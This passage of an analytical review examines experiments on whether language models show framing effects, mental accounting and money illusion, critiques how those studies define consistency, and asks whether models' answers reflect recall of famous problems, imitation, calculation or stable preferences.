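Training in mathematical reasoning seems to separate the two groups. Some developers publish a conversational and a reasoning version of the same model, which allows a fairly close comparison. The conversational version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, chose between losses almost at random, while the version trained for mathematics chose almost the same way every time and stayed close to the benchmark. Ge and colleagues found a similar contrast in a larger Qwen model and in Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. Size made some difference, but a mid-sized reasoning model, Qwen3-30B, came closer to the benchmark than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

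The Allen Institute also publishes the intermediate stages of Olmo's training. The reasoning version was already close to the benchmark after its first round of fine-tuning. The conversational version started from the same point, but its further training apparently moved it away from the benchmark. This is some evidence against the claim that capability brings coherence, because the same starting model became more or less consistent depending on what its developers trained it to do next. The pairs don't show whether reasoning versions have learned to compare gambles better or just write out more working before they answer.

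A near-perfect match with the benchmark also doesn't show what utility function a model has, if it has one. Ge and colleagues fitted two forms of prospect theory to the choices. Both include a number for attitude to risk, where values below 1 indicate caution and values above 1 a liking for risk. For GPT-5.1, the two forms gave 0.87 and 1.33, and both fitted the model's answers on the described gambles almost perfectly. With only three pairs of gambles, a cautious chooser and a risk-seeking one can give the same answers, so the test can't distinguish them. Ge and colleagues also warn against treating the fitted numbers as precise.

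### When "lose" changes the outcome

These results are weaker evidence about framing than they seem, because the loss versions describe different outcomes from the gain versions. Ge and colleagues made the loss versions by putting the word "Lose" in front of the same amounts, so a choice between a sure gain of 3,500 and an 80 percent chance of gaining 5,000 becomes a choice between a sure loss of 3,500 and an 80 percent chance of losing 5,000. Someone who takes the sure option ends up 3,500 richer in one version and 3,500 poorer in the other.

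The loss version redescribes the gain version only if it includes an opening sum, like the 1,000 and 2,000 in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 pair of problems. For example, the respondent could first receive 5,000 and then choose between a sure loss of 1,500 and a 20 percent chance of losing all 5,000. The final outcomes would then be the same as in the gain version.

The measure of consistency in the study assumes that a consistent chooser will switch options when gains become losses. Write p(gain) and p(loss) for the share of answers that pick the same option in the two versions. The score is 1 minus the average of

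|p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|.

A chooser who goes by averages switches, taking the gamble when its average gain of 4,000 is set against a sure gain of 3,500, and taking the sure loss of 3,500 when the gamble's average loss is 4,000. But other coherent choosers need not switch. For example, a very cautious person might own 6,000 and have a utility of −1,000,000/w for total wealth w. This person's expected utilities are as follows, and the number closer to zero is better.

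| | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | −105.3 | −106.1 |
| Losses | −400.0 | −833.3 |

This person takes the sure option both times, follows expected utility theory throughout, and scores 0 on this pair. Someone with the usual human pattern, who takes the sure gain but gambles on the loss, scores a perfect 1, as does a group that splits evenly in both versions. This may explain why Ge and colleagues found, to their surprise, that people seemed much less affected by gain and loss framing than conversational models were.

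The argument that reasoning models are free of framing effects therefore has to be indirect. It relies on Kahneman and Tversky's point that framing doesn't affect someone who chooses only by average outcome. This is reasonable for gambles with unequal averages, but in the disease problem the averages are equal, so something else has to determine the choice, and it could be the wording.

### The same outcomes in other words

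Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, ran a test without this problem. They wrote four scenarios about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, each with 600 people, hectares or other units at risk. A safe option saved a third of them for certain, and a gamble saved either all or none. Every scenario had a gain version and a loss version with the same facts, so "200 people are saved for certain" in the gain version became "400 people will die for certain" in the loss version.

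The six models answered without extended reasoning and made 11,519 choices in total. When given only the scenario, all six chose the safe option much less often under the loss wording. The difference ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, so the framing effect has not disappeared from conversational models. Some of these differences are larger than the 50 points that Tversky and Kahneman found in students, although the scenarios differed.

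The size of the effect also depended on the exact sentences. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each scenario that kept the numbers and the gain or loss wording. Across the three versions, the difference between gain and loss scenarios varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

They left out reasoning models because Ge and colleagues had found them largely insensitive to framing. But the loss versions behind that finding changed the outcomes, so neither study gave a reasoning model the kind of test that all six conversational models failed.

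### Reading before choosing

The experiment mainly tested whether more information would weaken the effect. In some runs, a model first saw the titles of seven cards, such as "Cost", "Timing" and "Worst case". It picked at most two, three or four of them, read their information about each option, and then chose an option.

| Model | Safe choices without cards (gain / loss) | Difference | Safe choices with up to four cards (gain / loss) | Difference |
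|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 100% / 96% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 100% / 94% | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 100% / 90% | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 98% / 92% | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 99% / 68% | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 100% / 34% | 66 |

Chandramouli and Gernand calculated the differences before rounding, so a few are a point off.

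Reading two cards reduced the difference in every model, but reading more did not always reduce it further. Qwen3's difference rose from 2 points with two cards to 10 with four, and GPT-4o mini's rose from 36 to 66, which was higher than with no cards. Chandramouli and Gernand had decided in advance that a difference under 10 points would matter little in practice. Only two of the 18 combinations of model and card limit were clearly below that threshold.

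Even the large reductions are hard to interpret. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, for instance by adding side effects or delays, and when models could open three or four cards, they nearly always opened "Worst case". Most models already chose the safe option almost every time under the gain wording, so the difference could shrink only if they chose it more often under the loss wording, and the cards gave them reasons to. GPT-4.1 may have become less sensitive to wording, or it may have seen enough drawbacks to the gamble to avoid it under either wording.

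Other explanations are possible. The cards described outcomes both as kept and as lost, so a prompt with several cards contained both wordings. The prompt also had a different format when there were no cards, which could account for part of the drop between zero and two cards. A set of cards that favoured neither option would help separate these effects.

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the difference that remained after reading came from one scenario, an outbreak in which 400 people will die for certain. Without it, the models' differences were between 0 and 3 points whenever they could read cards. The scenario closely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, so familiarity may have made the bias worse. Texts about that problem report how people answer it and explain why their answers are inconsistent, so a model could learn either to copy the bias or to avoid it. The explicit mention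 of deaths may also have been enough to make the bias worse. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test which explanation is correct.

They also gave 198 students the original scenarios and let them open up to four cards. When students opened at most one, they chose the safe option in 69 percent of the gain scenarios and 49 percent of the loss scenarios. When they opened more, there was no clear difference. This does not show that reading more protects people from framing, because the students chose how much to read, and the gain scenarios always came first and covered different topics from the loss scenarios.

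### Always taking the safe option

A model can pass a framing test by following a fixed default, as the program that always prints the first option does. For example, a model trained to be cautious might always recommend the certain option. It would then show no framing effect in the disease problem, even if the certain option saved only one person.

The two ways of writing a loss version have opposite weaknesses when a chooser always takes the safe option. Such a chooser easily passes a true redescription, but it looks inconsistent when gains become losses of the same size. The table applies both tests to four invented choosers, using the disease problem for redescription and the choice between 3,500 and 5,000 for the change from gains to losses.

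| Chooser | Same outcomes in other words | Gains turned into losses |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest average, and the safe option in a tie | No framing effect | Consistent |
| Always takes the safe option | No framing effect | Inconsistent |
| Coherent but very cautious | No framing effect | Inconsistent |
| Safe with gains, gambles with losses | Framing effect | Consistent |

Neither test can distinguish a chooser that always picks the safe option by default from one that is coherent but cautious. To separate them, an experimenter has to make the safe option gradually worse. If the gamble has a one-third chance of saving all 600 people, the certain programme could save 200, then 150, then 100, and so on. A chooser that cares about the number of survivors will eventually switch to the gamble unless it is extremely cautious, while one that picks the safe option by default will never switch.

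This would also reveal framing effects that the usual test misses. Suppose a model chooses the certain programme if it saves at least 100 people when the question is about lives saved, but at least 170 when it is about deaths. At the usual figure of 200, the model chooses the certain programme under both wordings and seems unbiased. At 150, it chooses the certain programme only when the question is about lives saved.

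### A steady choice with shifting probabilities

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in Jev, a model TypeSafe built to make fast decisions for other software. Jev returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of written text. The researchers gave it a version of the classic framing problem and an edited version, each worded once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses.

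Jev's choices showed almost no framing effect. On the classic problem, it took the certain option in all 500 trials with the gain wording and in 97 percent of trials with the loss wording. On the edited problem, it took the certain option in all 1,000 trials.

On the classic problem, the loss wording raised the average probability of the gamble by 34 points, from roughly 5 percent to roughly 40, a shift in the same direction as the human bias. Nearly all of Jev's choices stayed the same because it chooses the option with the higher probability, and the gamble usually remained the less probable one. On the edited problem, the loss wording lowered the probability of the gamble by about 11 points, the opposite of its effect on people.

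This could matter a lot in practice. A company might let its software act alone when Jev gives an option a probability of at least 80 percent, and otherwise have an employee decide. On the classic problem, the software would usually act alone under the gain wording and refer the decision to an employee under the loss wording, even though Jev preferred the same option both times.

The same thing can happen with an ordinary language model if an experimenter always records its most probable answer. Asking the question many times helps if the settings allow less probable answers. Ge and colleagues did this, as did Chandramouli and Gernand, so their results would show a change in an answer's probability from 95 to 60 percent, which recording only the most probable answer would hide.

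The probabilities showed another bias in Jev. Sunk-cost questions test whether someone will put more money into a poor project because they have already spent some on it. In all 2,000 trials, Jev refused to invest, but mentioning earlier spending raised its probability of investing from about 1 percent or less to between 6 and 9 percent.

Another task in the study shows that a correct answer to one famous question can tell us little about how a model answers similar ones. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The second can never be more likely than the first. Jev answered the classic version correctly in all 500 trials but got an adapted version wrong every time in another 500. Across 30 further scenarios, it was wrong 54 percent of the time. Its nearly unbiased choices on the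 framing problems come from just two scenarios, so they may not hold for others either.

### Votes, advice and leading questions

Reasoning before answering may reduce sensitivity to wording without removing it. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to imagine a vote by every living person. Anyone who votes A survives, but those who vote B die if fewer than half the voters choose B. One wording starts with what happens to "you" if you choose A. The other describes the outcome for the group and includes the fact that everyone survives if most people choose B. Models voted B in 4.3 percent of trials with the first wording and 68.8 percent with the second.

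Among answers that came with a reasoning trace, the share voting B rose substantially, from 0.3 to 25.4 percent. Among the others, it rose from 5.4 to 81.1 percent. Wang and Zhang present this comparison as exploratory. Fewer than a quarter of the answers had a trace, so the two sets may also differ in which models they contain.

A change of vote is not necessarily a mistake, because the best vote depends on what everyone else will do. Someone who thinks the group wording will persuade others to vote B has a good reason to vote B too. The disease problem tests consistency better because nobody else's choice affects the outcome.

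Wording also affects the advice models give. Chandramouli and Gernand summarise a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, who stated the same probability as a gain or as a loss in requests for high-stakes advice. Across seven models, this changed the type of recommendation in about a third of the matched sets. Most changes were to or from an uncertain answer rather than direct reversals. The effect was smaller when the probabilities were first put into a standard form, as Kahneman and Tversky had suggested it would be for people.

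Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, studied leading questions, which they also call framing. They gave nine openly available models a set of facts about, say, a dispute with a shop, and asked which area of law it belonged to. The questions suggested a right or wrong answer in many phrasings, such as "Is this a consumer question?" and "This is not a consumer question, correct?" These two questions have opposite right answers, so a model with a fixed default of agreeing gets only half of them right. Kim and colleagues found that a model could have high average accuracy and still rarely answer every phrasing correctly for the same set of facts.

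Several models in these experiments are no longer new, including the leading reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested. Wang and Zhang included 14 Claude models and 18 GPT models but reported only totals for each family, which could hide a large difference between the oldest and newest models. Chandramouli and Gernand used a more recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, to write their paraphrases but did not test it on the scenarios.

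## Experiments on mental accounting

Researchers have tested language models on mental accounting much less than on framing, and many of the models they tested are now old. Some tests measure whether a model treats one dollar like any other, as fungibility requires. Others use questions about how someone would feel about winning or losing money, and a model can give the usual human answer to those without making any mistake about money.

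### The lost ticket as a lost investment

Malberg and colleagues turned the theatre-ticket problem into a pair of business decisions. In one version, a manager has made an investment and lost it for good, and the model is asked whether to make another like it. In the other, the manager has lost the same amount in an unrelated way, and the model is asked whether to go ahead with the planned investment. The models answered on a seven-point scale and could reason about the options before choosing one. The test set contains 1,000 pairs, five for each of 200 management scenarios.

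A model that gives the same rating in both versions scores 0. Otherwise, the score is the difference between the two ratings divided by the higher rating, and it is positive if the ratings differ in the same direction as people's. For example, a model that rates investing at 2 after losing the first investment and at 6 after the unrelated loss scores (6 − 2)/6, or about 0.67.

GPT-4o averaged 0.74 on mental accounting, well above its 0.48 on framing. Most other models probably scored much lower, because mental accounting ranked fifteenth of the 30 biases by average score across all 20 models, and the tenth-ranked bias averaged only 0.24. Across all 30 biases, Malberg and colleagues saw no clear relation between how capable a model was and how biased it was.

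Replacing the ticket with an investment is a problem because a manager who loses an investment may learn a lot about it, while a theatregoer who loses a ticket learns nothing about the play. A manager who spent $50,000 on an advertising campaign that brought in no customers has a good reason not to buy the same campaign again, but she would have no such reason if a burst pipe had cost her the $50,000. A high score could therefore mean that a model learns from failure. The results are also for older models, as all 20 date from 2024 or earlier.

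### Adding up gains and losses

Mental accounting also covers how people combine gains and losses. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, includes questions on this from a 1985 paper by Thaler. In one, people judge who is happier, Person A, who wins $50 in one lottery and $25 in another, or Person B, who wins $75 in one lottery. Mental accounting predicts that people will say A. It also predicts that two tax bills, for $100 and $50, are more upsetting than one for $150, and that winning $100 and then paying $80 for a damaged rug feels worse than just winning $20.

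All three predictions follow if each additional dollar matters less than the one before and losses matter more than gains. For example, a gain of x dollars might add √x to someone's happiness, and a loss of x dollars might subtract 2√x.

| Outcomes counted separately | Effect on happiness | Single outcome | Effect on happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win $50 and win $25 | +12.1 | Win $75 | +8.7 |
| Owe $100 and owe $50 | −34.1 | Owe $150 | −24.5 |
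| Win $100 and pay $80 | −7.9 | Win $20 | +4.5 |

Both people have the same dollar total in each row, so someone who treats money as fungible should see no difference between them. But the survey offers only "Person A" and "Person B" as answers. The questions are also about how other people feel. An economist who treats her own money as fungible should still answer "Person A" to the lottery question if that is how people react. The same is true of a model, so these questions test knowledge of people at least as much as mental accounting.

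In *Can LLMs Mimic Human-Like Mental Accounting and Behavioral Biases?*, Leng (2024) studied how models combine outcomes in English, Chinese, Spanish and French. In Spanish and French, the models weighed gains and losses much as people do, including giving more weight to losses, but in English and Chinese they did not. They also didn't combine or separate outcomes in the way that would please people most, perhaps because they reacted more strongly to losses and less strongly to gains. When outcomes arrived over time, people typically kept only gains separate, but models in every language except English tended to keep losses separate too. In all four languages, the models distinguished paying for something to use now from paying for something to use later, as people do.

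These results also come from older models. The differences between languages are more relevant to coherence than the resemblance to people. A good translation describes the same outcomes, so a model that dislikes losses more in Spanish than in English violates description invariance, even if its answers in both languages resemble people's.

Yee and Sharma, in *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro were less biased than people on most measures. The models weighed losses 1.12 to 1.90 times as heavily as gains, compared with 2.25 times for people. Yee and Sharma also measured the disposition effect, which is the tendency of investors to sell shares that have risen and keep shares that have fallen. One explanation for the effect is that people avoid closing a mental account at a loss. The ratio measuring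 the effect was 1.6 for people and between 0.01 and 0.21 for the models.

This second result probably does not show less bias. On the usual definition of the ratio, an investor who ignores past gains and losses scores about 1, so an investor who scores 0.01 sells losers and almost never sells winners. Malberg and colleagues found the same reversal in their models, which on average strongly preferred to sell whichever asset had fallen. Past gains and losses still affect such a model's decisions, but in the opposite direction from people's.

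### Real value and face value

The most recent test with classic survey questions concerns money illusion, the tendency to judge sums of money by their face value rather than by what they will buy. In *Money Illusion in Large Language Models*, Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione (2025) gave a 1997 survey by Eldar Shafir, Peter Diamond and Tversky to six models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview). They used twelve scenarios, two of them about mental accounting, and asked each model every question ten times through its free chat interface, for a total of 60 answers per question.

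In the first scenario, Ann gets a 2 percent raise in a year without inflation and Barbara gets a 5 percent raise in a year with 4 percent inflation, so Ann gains more in real terms. The table shows how often the models and the people in the original survey gave the answer that takes inflation or current value into account.

| Question | Model answers, out of 60 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Is Ann or Barbara better off economically? | 59 | 71% |
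| Which of them is happier? | 28 | 36% |
| Which is more likely to leave her job? | 49 | 35% |
| Who made the best deal on a house? | 59 | 37% |
| All prices and incomes are up 25%. Are you as likely to buy an armchair? | 40 | 55% |
| Are you as likely to sell a desk? | 39 | 42% |
| Which sales contract do you choose, with real profits explained? | 60 | 81% |
| The same contracts, described neutrally | 43 | 54% |
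| The same contracts, described in face-value terms | 36 | 59% |
| What does it cost you to drink a bottle of wine that has gone up in value? | 58 | 20% |
| Which bookseller made the better deal? | 14 | 13% |
| Which of two firms has more trouble with morale? | 20 | 43% |
| Which firm's editor is more likely to leave? | 15 | 38% |

Ciganovic and colleagues conclude that the models mostly judge money in real terms when a question is objective, and answer more like people when it is subjective. The models' answers about the house sales, and to the two questions about Ann's and Barbara's finances and happiness, fit this conclusion well. But the human-like answers to subjective questions may not be errors. Most people asked in 1997 thought Barbara would be happier, and a model that agrees with them could be right about how people feel.

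The two mental-accounting questions don't fit the pattern. One asks what drinking a bottle of wine feels like it costs, when the bottle was bought for $20 and would now sell for $75. Drinking it means giving up $75, whatever the owner once paid, and the models nearly always gave that answer, even though the question was about feeling. The bookselling question is about business, but most answers to it matched the human ones. Tom's shop paid $20 for each copy of a book, and he sold them at $44. Joe's shop bought the same book a year later for $22, after 10 percent inflation, and he sold it at $45. If both sales happen at the same time, Joe did better, because the original cost no longer matters and he got a dollar more per copy. The models chose Tom, who has the larger accounting profit, in 46 of the 60 answers.

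A model could also choose Tom for a good reason. If it assumed that Tom sold his books a year before Joe did, Tom's $44 was worth $48.40 in Joe's dollars, and Tom made the better deal. The choice alone does not show whether the model read the question this way or made a mistake about historical cost.

The contract questions also test framing. One contract fixes the price of some computers two years ahead, and the other lets it follow inflation. The models always chose the inflation-linked contract when the question explained what inflation would do to real profits, but only 36 times out of 60 when it described the contracts in face-value terms. Their rate fell by 40 percentage points, compared with 22 for people. Several of these models can reason at length, so this is some evidence that newer models remain sensitive to wording. The evidence is weaker because only the real-profits version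 says that production costs rise with prices, which is a reason to prefer the inflation-linked contract.

Ciganovic and colleagues call the study exploratory and say firm conclusions would need a larger dataset. They used only one wording of most questions. They also pooled the six models' answers, so 40 correct answers out of 60 could mean that two models were always wrong or that all six were wrong a third of the time. Some models also recognised the questions as tests of money illusion, and a few answers mentioned the original study.

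### Better beliefs, more human preferences

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that progress in AI models increases some biases and reduces others. They tested a large advanced model, a smaller advanced model and an older model from each of four families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. Each model answered each of sixteen questions 100 times.

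Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay. The other ten were about beliefs, such as the chance of tails after a coin has just landed heads. Bini and colleagues classed each answer as rational, human-like (matching the usual human error), or neither. The table gives the percentages of rational and human-like answers, in that order, for the preference questions.

| Preference question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
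|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 pair with 1,000 or 2,000 received first | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 |
| Even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 | 100 / 0 | 34 / 66 | 12 / 88 | 100 / 0 |
| One-in-a-thousand chance of $5,000, or a sure $5, as gains and as losses | 92 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 28 / 0 |
| Trip to save $5 on a cheap or an expensive calculator | 19 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
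| Bet on an urn with known or unknown contents | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| $100 now or $110 a day later, today and in a month | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 7 / 93 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, and Llama 3 70B to five.

Across the four families, the large advanced models were about 23 percentage points less likely than the older ones to answer a preference question rationally, but about 41 points more likely to answer a belief question rationally. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten.

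Tests with charts had similar results. When forecasting the next value in a series of numbers, large models judged well how long its ups and downs would last, while small models overestimated it, as people do. But the large models also overestimated it when forecasting five steps ahead. In a separate investment task, the most eye-catching movements in a share's price affected large models' decisions more than small models'.

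The more advanced models had less consistent preferences. If this trend held generally, it would count against the claim that more capable models are more coherent. But the trend in preferences rests on only six questions. Also, although the current draft dates from January 2026, the models came out between 2022 and 2024, before reasoning models became common.

The format probably made careful answers less likely as well. Models had to state their choice before explaining it, so they couldn't work through the question first. The reasoning models that Ge and colleagues later tested came close to the expected-payoff benchmark on gambles, which are also questions about preferences. The trend Bini and colleagues found may therefore be specific to conversational models of that period rather than a general effect of capability.

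Their scoring is also stricter than expected utility theory. On the 1979 pair, they counted a model as rational only if it chose the safe option in both versions. They put a model that gambled both times under "neither", although the theory allows both patterns. This kind of scoring may explain why Claude 3 Opus got zero in both columns on the calculator question. The urn question has a different weakness, because someone who thinks red and black are equally likely in both urns is indifferent between the urns and loses nothing by always choosing the one with known contents.

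The calculator question comes closest to testing mental accounting. Three of the four large models usually gave the human-like answer, making the trip only for the cheap calculator. But the effect had nearly disappeared in the 2025 replication with people, which makes it more likely that the models were reproducing the published result and less likely that they had picked up an ordinary human habit.

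### Telling a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the biases. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions. Telling it to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points on preference questions and had no clear effect on belief questions. These effects are small, but a chooser with settled preferences of its own would not change those preferences because of one sentence about who it is.

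Some prompts added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, but this had no clear benefit over the single sentence. Others added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the model to avoid the mistakes described. On the three questions about prospect theory, this summary and instruction cut rational answers by 29 points and raised human-like answers by 20, so the models' errors were probably not due to ignorance of the theory.

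The models also labelled each answer as intuitive or analytical. Answers labelled analytical were about 40 percentage points more likely to be rational, and the rational-investor instruction made that label more common. But the models wrote the labels after choosing their answers, so a label may describe the answer better than the process that produced it.

### Questions without a right answer

Greater capability might improve beliefs without improving preferences, perhaps because most belief questions have an answer that is right on its own. For example, the chance of tails on a fair coin is one half, whatever the earlier flips were. In the 1979 pair, neither choice is wrong by itself, but the combination can be.

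Belief questions have correct answers, so a developer can check a model's answer and reward it for being correct. But a person who rates answers about preferences one at a time has nothing to check them against. A rater could approve of "take the guaranteed $500" in one conversation and "take the chance of losing nothing" in another, because each sounds sensible, and not notice that they conflict.

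Bini and colleagues similarly conjecture, without testing it, that larger models have better beliefs because they have more data and computing power, and more humanlike preferences partly because developers train them on people's judgements of their answers. If they are right, models could keep improving on every test that has correct answers while their preferences stayed inconsistent. Making those preferences consistent would then require training that compares answers across questions.

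Fungibility falls between the two. A ticket's value is a matter of taste, but the rule that losing a $10 bill and losing a $10 ticket leave the owner equally poor is arithmetic. A model could apply that rule when a question looks like an economics exercise and ignore it when the question looks like a request for personal advice. The wine and calculator results would fit this pattern, although they come from different models.

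### Paying with a gift card

Nobody appears to have published results for the lost-ticket problem on models released in 2026. In the closest test of fungibility, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026, *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*) asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro, to choose between a standard and a more expensive version of each of 100 products. In one comparison, the buyer paid either from a checking account or with a gift card or credit, and kept whatever was left over in both cases.

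The gift-card wording made the models 36 percent more likely on average to choose the expensive version, which would, for example, raise its share of choices from 25 to 34 percent. This was the smallest effect among the five kinds of context Sun and colleagues tried. Describing the purchase as a small treat rather than an ordinary purchase, for instance, raised expensive choices by 248 percent.

This suggests that the label on money still affects the choices of recent models, at least on average. However, a gift card usually works in only one shop, unlike money in a checking account, so a rational buyer might spend the card more freely. That could explain some of the 36 percent.

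Reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect of context. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reasoned before answering, and context still affected their answers. Sun and colleagues also ran four smaller Qwen models with extended reasoning and found that it could increase the effect. Choosing the expensive product is not a mistake in itself here, so reasoning may just produce better arguments for whatever the context suggests.

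With the context held fixed, the models consistently bought less of the expensive version as its price rose and more as its quality improved. But changes in context usually did not affect them as a leading theory of human choice predicts. According to the theory, a shopper who thinks of jam as a treat pays more attention to quality and less to price. Among the models for which Sun and colleagues could measure this, only 26 percent of the combinations of model and context showed both changes. So the models may depart from fungibility for different reasons than people do, and a theory of human shoppers may not reliably predict when they will.

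A cleaner test would use cash in both versions and change only where it came from or what the buyer had set it aside for. The experimenter could then raise the price step by step until the model stopped buying. If the model treats money as fungible, it should stop at the same price in both versions, provided the buyer has the same total to spend.

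## Experiments that separate recall, imitation and calculation

A model might give the same answer to both versions of the disease problem for at least four reasons. It might recall the problem and the answer that textbooks recommend. It might imitate a rational adviser, because the question looks like one such an adviser would answer. It might calculate the payoffs, as it would for a school exercise. Or it might have stable preferences of its own, which the wording doesn't affect, and only in that case would the answer be a sign that the model has goals.

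The explanations predict different things when an experimenter changes the question.

| Explanation | Unfamiliar story with the same structure | New role or label in the prompt | Options with equal average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the textbook problem | Consistency weakens or disappears | Little change while the problem is recognisable | Consistent only on the famous problem |
| Imitates a rational adviser | Stays consistent | Answers change with the person imitated | Picks what such an adviser would pick |
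| Calculates the payoffs as a task | Stays consistent if the payoffs are clear | Little change while the task is the same | Calculation gives no answer, so something else decides |
| Has stable preferences of its own | Stays consistent | The same preferences show through | The same preference wherever the outcomes are the same |

Recall, imitation and calculation can also combine. For instance, a model might calculate payoffs because it is imitating an economist. Recall and imitation can produce biased answers as easily as unbiased ones.

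### What models know about the tests

A model can recall a test only if its training data included the test or descriptions of the test and its results, which is called contamination. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, measured how well 21 models knew four common questionnaires about personality and values. They hid the most informative word in each item and asked the model to supply it. GPT-5 got it right 79 percent of the time, and the average model 39 percent. They also asked models to aim for a particular score on each item. GPT-5 missed by an average of 0.10 points, whereas random answers would miss by about 2.

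Some of Han and colleagues' other results are weaker evidence of contamination. Models were very good at identifying which trait an item measures, but anyone can guess that "I see myself as someone who is reserved" concerns extraversion. When asked for the text of an item by its number, the average model produced something about as close to the original as a plain definition of the trait, though GPT-5 came much closer.

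None of the four questionnaires tests economic choices, but the disease problem is at least as famous as they are, and some of the models that took the money-illusion survey recognised it. A model that knows a test well could answer it consistently without being consistent about anything else.

### Naming the experiment

The most direct attempt to separate the explanations is PsyAgentBench, a set of classic psychology experiments adapted for language models (Bose, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, September 2026). In half the conditions, the prompt named the experiment, for example as a study on anchoring bias, and in the other half it presented the same task as routine work. The task had either its textbook content or invented content with the same structure, such as a fictional logistics failure in place of the disease outbreak. Some prompts also gave the model a one-sentence personality,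 either agreeable or sceptical. Bose released 41,904 trials.

The framing experiment used gpt-oss-120B, an openly available reasoning model from OpenAI. The table gives the framing effect, which is how many percentage points more often the model chose the sure option when the question was about gains rather than losses. In people, the effect is about 50 points.

| Content | Experiment named? | No personality | Agreeable | Sceptical |
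|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | No | 2.0 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Textbook | Yes | 61.9 | 56.2 | −31.9 |
| Invented | No | 1.9 | 3.7 | −14.4 |
| Invented | Yes | 78.7 | 53.7 | −45.6 |

Without the name or a personality, the model was almost perfectly consistent on both problems. This counts against recall as the explanation, because the invented story should have been unfamiliar. The result also provides a kind of evidence that the gambling experiments with reasoning models lacked, because the two versions of the disease problem describe the same outcomes.

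The model was consistent because it took the sure option nearly every time under both wordings. Both options in the disease problem save the same number of people on average, so comparing the averages cannot have produced this choice. It could come from caution about lives, from imitating a careful adviser, or from a fixed habit of choosing whatever is certain. Making the sure option gradually worse would help to distinguish a habit from a preference, but Bose did not do this.

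Naming the experiment produced a larger framing effect than the human one. On the textbook problem, the model chose the sure option in 99.4 percent of gain trials and 37.5 percent of loss trials. If it had been reproducing the published figures from memory, the effect should have been larger on the textbook problem than on the invented one, but it was smaller. Bose suggests that the model may instead have learned the general script of a framing experiment, in which people are supposed to answer the two versions differently, and followed it. The name might also have revealed what result the experimenter hoped to see. Giving a task the wrong name could test whether the model follows the name or the task, but nobody has yet tried this.

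The sceptical personality reversed the effect when the experiment had a name. Without a name, it cut the share of sure choices to around half under both wordings. So one sentence about being "skeptical" and "independent-minded" removed most of the model's apparent preference for safety. That fits imitation better than a stable preference, but it doesn't rule out an underlying preference, because a model told to be sceptical may just be playing a part.

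Another experiment found calculation and imitation in the same reply. In Solomon Asch's study of conformity, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer, and they went along with it about a third of the time. gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt didn't name the study, but followed it in 83.3 percent of trials when the prompt did. In those replies it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean that a model failed to work out the right one.

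The conformity experiment also included a result that looks like recall. When given an agreeable personality and the name of the study, Llama 3.3 70B followed the group in 46.2 percent of trials with the textbook lines but only 3.8 percent with invented strings of symbols. The comparison is imperfect because Llama models made more mistakes on the symbols even without a group to follow.

In the sunk-cost test, mentioning past spending changed gpt-oss-120B's rate of continuing with a project by at most 1.9 percentage points under any condition, compared with about 35 for people. Naming the experiment made no difference, which is evidence against the idea that the model simply acts out whatever bias the prompt names. However, the prompts said that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, so a model only had to use that information to answer correctly.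 The result doesn't show what the model would do if the prospects were uncertain, which is when past spending is most likely to affect people's judgement.

A model can also look unbiased because it recalls the answer. In the anchoring experiment, gpt-oss-120B received a number before estimating a quantity. The number had no effect on its typical estimate of real quantities covered by general knowledge, but when the quantity was invented, its estimates almost exactly matched the number. That may be sensible, since the prompt contained no other information.

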